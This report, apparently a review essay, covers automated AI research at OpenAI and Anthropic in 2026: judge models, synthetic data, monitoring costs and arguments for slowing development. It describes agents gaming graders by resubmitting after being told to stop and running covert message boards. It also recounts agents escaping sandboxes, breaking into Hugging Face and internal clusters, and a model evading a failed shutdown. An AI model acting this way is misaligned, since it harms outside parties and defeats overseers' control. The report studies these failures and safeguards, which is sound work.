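Teams can't read every result, so they use models as judges. These judges make random errors, which agents can exploit. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that realised a model was grading their code changes and kept resubmitting the same changes until they got a good grade, even after people told them to stop. If a judge wrongly passes bad work 10% of the time, an agent that submits the same bad work ten times has a 65% chance of getting it passed. Taking the majority of three votes cuts the error rate on each try to 2.8%, but the agent still has a 25% chance over ten tries, so the team also has to refuse repeat submissions.

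Other errors are systematic. A model that grades its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, and in Epoch AI's tests models preferred their own output to better human work. Models from the same family may share these weaknesses. But the evidence that judges favour their own family is mixed. Prasad and colleagues tested Claude and GPT judges on agents from both families and found no significant favouritism. A third judge, from a family with no agents in the test, agreed with each of them more than 93% of the time.

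The integrity check in *Into the Unknown* is a harder case because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also got the best result. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues graded 30 of the papers again with a judge from Anthropic, twice as many passed. The new judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, but the difference could be chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, and so did the program that traces numbers, which uses no AI model. The ranking of the companies is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rate.

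To find out how far to trust a judge, a team has people grade a random sample of the same results without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include results the judge rejected. This gives two rates: the share *s* of sound results that the judge passes, and the share *f* of unsound results that it passes. If the judge passes a share *q* of everything, the true share of sound results is

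$$t = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If a judge passes 90% of sound results, 20% of unsound ones and 48% of all results, then only 40% of the results are sound, and a quarter of those it passes are unsound. If the human sample contains 50 unsound results, a measured *f* of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The percentage of verdicts on which judge and people agree can be misleading, because two graders who each pass 90% of results at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two members of Alfaqeeh's team reached 0.89 when they labelled figures independently. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* reached 0.87 overall but only 0.52 on a task with nothing to learn, where it was harder to say what counted as cheating. A team should calibrate a judge separately for each kind of work, and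 again once agents have had time to learn what it rewards.

### Training data written by models

Errors that pass these checks can end up in the next model. Much training data now comes from earlier models, for example as worked solutions to mathematics problems. If a model writes 100,000 solutions and 10% are wrong, its successor trains on 10,000 wrong solutions unless they are filtered out. Suppose a program compares each final answer with a known one, and removes 95% of the wrong solutions and 2% of the right ones. That leaves 500 wrong solutions among 88,700, or 0.6%. The program can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

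A check helps only if the agent runs it. In one campaign, the agents in *Athanor* started by training a model on existing examples, and most later turned to examples that the model itself had generated. Each agent displayed about 30 to 70 excerpts of its data in the first six hours, but only 2 to 12 in all the remaining time. These counts are minimums, but they suggest that the agents inspected their data less just as it became less trustworthy. Their inspections found answers in formats that the scoring program couldn't read, but they checked less often whether the answers were correct. One agent left a suspicious answer for a filter to catch, but never ran the filter, and a conversion program marked solutions as verified without comparing them with the expected answers.

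Generated data can also lose variety. If a topic makes up one example in a thousand and a model writes a thousand examples, the topic has a 37% chance of not appearing. A successor trained only on those examples has no examples of it to learn from, and each generation can lose more topics. Researchers call the extreme form of this model collapse. Keeping the original human-written data in every generation's training mix largely prevents it, and counting how often rare topics appear can reveal a loss of variety early.

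Benchmark contamination is a third problem, and it makes the others harder to detect. A model that has seen a benchmark may write training examples that paraphrase its questions, and Prasad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that paraphrases get past filters that look for matching text. A successor trained on these examples then scores well on that benchmark, whatever else it has inherited. Searching the training data for questions with similar meaning catches some of the paraphrases. Writing new test questions after the training data is complete is a stronger check.

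### Choosing what to run

Suppose 2% of a team's ideas work, and its tests detect 80% of those and wrongly pass 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 ideas, the tests pass 16 good ones and 49 bad ones. Now suppose agents supply 10,000 ideas, of which only 0.5% work. The tests pass 40 good ideas and about 500 bad ones. The team has more than doubled its real discoveries, but it has over eight times as many results to examine, and only 7% of them are real. A second test on fresh data would leave 32 good ideas and 25 bad ones, but it would take about 540 more experiments.

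Researchers with more compute still have to choose which experiments to run, because there is always another one to try. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Some of that work had presumably been waiting for chips, though OpenAI does not say how valuable it was.

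One way to rank experiments is by expected gain per unit of compute. A 50% chance of gaining 0.2 points is worth 0.1 points, and a 5% chance of gaining 3 points is worth 0.15, so if both experiments need the same compute, the one that might gain 3 points should run first. These probabilities are guesses, and an agent may guess high to get its proposal run. A team can record each agent's predictions and discount those from agents that have been too optimistic. Before the run, it can also ask which decision each possible result would change. If no result would change a decision, the experiment can wait, even if it needs little compute.

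The ladder of model sizes helps to ration compute. Suppose 100 changes are tested on the smallest model, ten with ten times the compute, and one with a hundred times the compute. Each stage then uses as much compute as 100 small runs, or 300 in total, plus the runs of the old recipe for comparison. Human attention needs similar rationing. People might read a one-line result for each of the 100 changes, a short report for each of the ten, and the code, data and logs for the one that may go into a large run.

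At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide what to scale up. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and it thinks compute may matter more as other limits ease. Designing evaluations may be one of those tasks. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic expect it to become a larger part of safety research.

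Agents may do better research when maximising a score isn't their priority. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which agents accidentally reached the top of their assigned metric almost at once. They spent the remaining time designing and pursuing new metrics, and produced a correct and useful result. The post reports that its best runs are generally those in which agents don't prioritise the metric. A few case studies can't establish this as a rule, and a team that gives agents this freedom will have to judge their results without a predefined score.

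## Keeping agents under control inside the company's systems

Agents that help build models need access to a company's code, chips, and training and testing systems. An agent that damages a shared service or a grader can spoil every experiment that relies on it, including the training of the next model. This risk grows as agents do more of the work, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

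The persistence that makes agents useful also makes them harder to contain. OpenAI tested a new model on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The new model found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which an agent's code runs. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

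### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. The first note, on 12 May, asked for a file that was missing from the agent's task. Two weeks later, agents were using the same service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how significant it was.

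In late June, agents gained administrator access to the package service, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, and they worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

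Over the following days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

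The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept going for days and gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this. Some agents refused to take part, and a few objected on the message board.

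The agents also attacked the systems that OpenAI uses for research. They replaced a trusted program for another security benchmark with a version they controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model regained control of the package service using material that earlier agents had left there, so shutting down one model does not undo what its agents have changed.

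The training process had probably suffered too. The model behind most of the intrusion was trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to that model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around their tasks, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to probe its surroundings in the security tests.

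OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The alert on 27 June also reached people in time, but they let the test continue.

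### The shutdown and the pause

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service, which runs agents' code during training, and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, some of it under new controls. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

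On 7 August, OpenAI restricted the use of Astra, its next model, after early evidence that the model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. It defines "critical" as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the restrictions, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments, and many projects had to wait until staff moved them there.

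In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, on top of the drop after the July shutdown. OpenAI reports that the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages also reveal how large the Astra work was. If *A* is the earlier Astra allocation and *B* the allocation to other models, then

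$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra's share of these chips therefore fell from about a quarter before the restrictions to about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%.

How much research OpenAI lost depends on how useful the replacement work was. Let *v* be the value of an hour of chip time on another model, relative to an hour on Astra. The net loss, as a share of the earlier Astra work, is

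$$0.592\,(1 - 0.85\,v)$$

The loss was 9% if the other work was just as valuable, 34% if it was half as valuable and 59% if it was worthless. The true figure is probably in the middle. Researchers presumably gave Astra those chips because they expected them to be more useful there, but methods that work on other models can often be used on Astra later. Part of the loss was safety work, since most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August was for testing the new safeguards.

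OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable under new controls and moves to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures also measure what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. But the August restrictions were meant to keep a dangerous model in secure environments, and they could do that without leaving any chips idle. A limit on one model is a weak way to slow AI development in general, because the company can use the same compute for a smaller model or to find better methods for the next one.

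The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring caught the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again. The delay of under three hours was a great improvement on the summer, when nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' behaviour and the shutdown, but it was still long enough for a fast agent to do serious damage.

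In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack the new defences before it resumed frontier training, and the models found further weaknesses.

### Anthropic's figures on oversight

Anthropic reports that agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and that its safeguards blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000. Its monitoring also flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week and passed about 50 of them to people.

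These counts show that a monitoring system exists and operates at scale, but they leave out the misbehaviour that it missed. Suppose the automatic monitors flag a share *r*~1~ of all serious cases, a second check passes a share *r*~2~ of those to people, and people then confirm *k* cases. The true number is

$$\frac{k}{r_1 r_2}$$

If people confirm 10 cases in a week, there are about 14 serious cases when the two shares are 90% and 80%, and 40 when both are 50%. Anthropic's published counts could be the same in both situations.

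People can estimate the missing cases by reading a random sample of transcripts that nobody flagged, but this works poorly for rare events. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. In a million transcripts, that would be 1,000 missed cases. Staging misbehaviour measures more directly how much the monitors catch, and METR has tested the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic from the outside.

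Changes in the counts are also hard to interpret. Fewer blocked actions could mean that agents behave better, that they have moved to safer tasks or that the monitors have become worse at spotting trouble. The last possibility is a concern because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

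A flag is also only useful if somebody acts on it. A count like Anthropic's would have included OpenAI's alert of 27 June as a case that monitoring caught and people reviewed. It would be more informative to publish how many reviewed cases were serious, how long each one took to stop and how many cases were discovered in some other way.

Anthropic has also disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July. A single week is weak evidence of the usual share, because one large training run can change it. If such a run doubled the company's research compute that week, the same safety work would have been about 12% of the usual total. The share also depends on what counts as safety work, and some valuable safety work, such as tightening agents' permissions, uses hardly any compute.

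### What each safeguard costs

A company can limit what its agents can access, isolate the computers they run on, record and monitor their actions, or make them wait for a person's approval. Each slows research in a different way.

Access limits restrict an agent to the permissions its task requires. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one login for the package service, so when one agent found a weakness, the others could use it too. Separate logins with narrow permissions reduce this risk and take little effort once they are in place. But agents will sometimes need access that nobody foresaw. Claude could diagnose Anthropic's crashing training jobs because an engineer had given it access to the cluster, and with narrower permissions it would have had to stop and ask for that access.

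Isolation protects the rest of the company even if an agent takes over its own machine. The main drawback is the extra engineering work. OpenAI says its stricter environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", because staff had to check each type of work and often rebuild it before it could resume. Agents cut off from the internet also can't download a missing file or look up documentation, so some tasks become impossible. An agent in this position wrote the first note on the message board. A company that isolates its agents therefore has to check that their tasks are still possible. OpenAI is also now training its models to report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it.

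OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed supply of 100 chips, a company could therefore use about 83 to run agents and 17 to monitor them. If the monitors run alongside the agents, the agents do not have to wait, but some harm may occur before anyone responds. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they must pause the work. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after detection even if everything goes to plan. Checking each action before it happens would avoid this delay but slow down every step.

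Human approval is by far the slowest safeguard. One person spending ten seconds on each of a billion decisions would need about 1,400 working years. Even an agent that needs approval only after every two hours of work loses a fifth of its time if it waits half an hour for each one, and far more at night, when waits are longer. People who approve hundreds of requests may also stop reading them. Even the professional analysts in Anthropic's trial usually went along with the agent. Approval is most useful for the few actions that are hard to reverse or that affect many other projects, such as starting a very large training run, changing an evaluator or giving an agent new permissions.

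The safeguards also have to be independent. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents inside them could reach the package service, which did, so one weak service was enough to defeat the network limits. The company now uses separate controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so that a single failure should not let agents out.

### The case for slowing down

Leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic now argue that AI development should slow down. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this argument in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and believes no company has solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

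The argument rests mainly on generalisation. Training can reward good behaviour in the situations it covers, but more capable agents increasingly meet situations it did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while they broke into computers. Developers therefore need to see how a model reasons, and Pachocki gives three reasons why reading its chain of thought is becoming less reliable:

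- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to train those messages, which can also teach a model to change how its reasoning looks.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning out.

Pachocki wants governments to require safety standards for further development, enforced by outside auditors, public agencies or international bodies. Until such standards are in place, he hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily.

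Anthropic's chief executive also wants AI development to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of the most advanced AI more broadly.

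Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument against slowing down, because other people will soon have models that can attack computer systems, and better models can find and repair the weaknesses first. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this reasoning circular, since it uses more powerful AI to counter the danger of powerful AI. It isn't entirely circular, because a company can use its existing models to repair software while it delays training the next one. The need for defence justifies training the next model without delay only if today's models are too weak for the job, or if attackers would soon have stronger ones.

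A harder objection is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the same is true of countries. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei's answer is to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American limits on chip exports. But China may see little reason to accept limits on its AI from a country that is also restricting its access to chips.

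Critics can also point to what the companies do. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before, close to the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards. That may be true, but the same argument could justify almost any pace. OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence that a company is willing to slow down, although both came after its safeguards had failed.

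Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to a different part of Amodei's case, the claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. If careful engineering might not be enough, a moderately slower pace might not be enough either.

Slowing down could also delay safety research. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally, and that chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. After the July incident, OpenAI reduced this delay by moving safety projects to the new secure environments first.

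Some proposals would therefore limit how companies use their compute instead of limiting particular models. The American think tank IFP suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move resources to safety research or to serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

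A limit of this kind would cover the shift that OpenAI saw in August, because moving chips from Astra to another model would not reduce the total spent on capabilities. But Dean and Larsen warn that simple logs would be too easy to manipulate. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult when the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.
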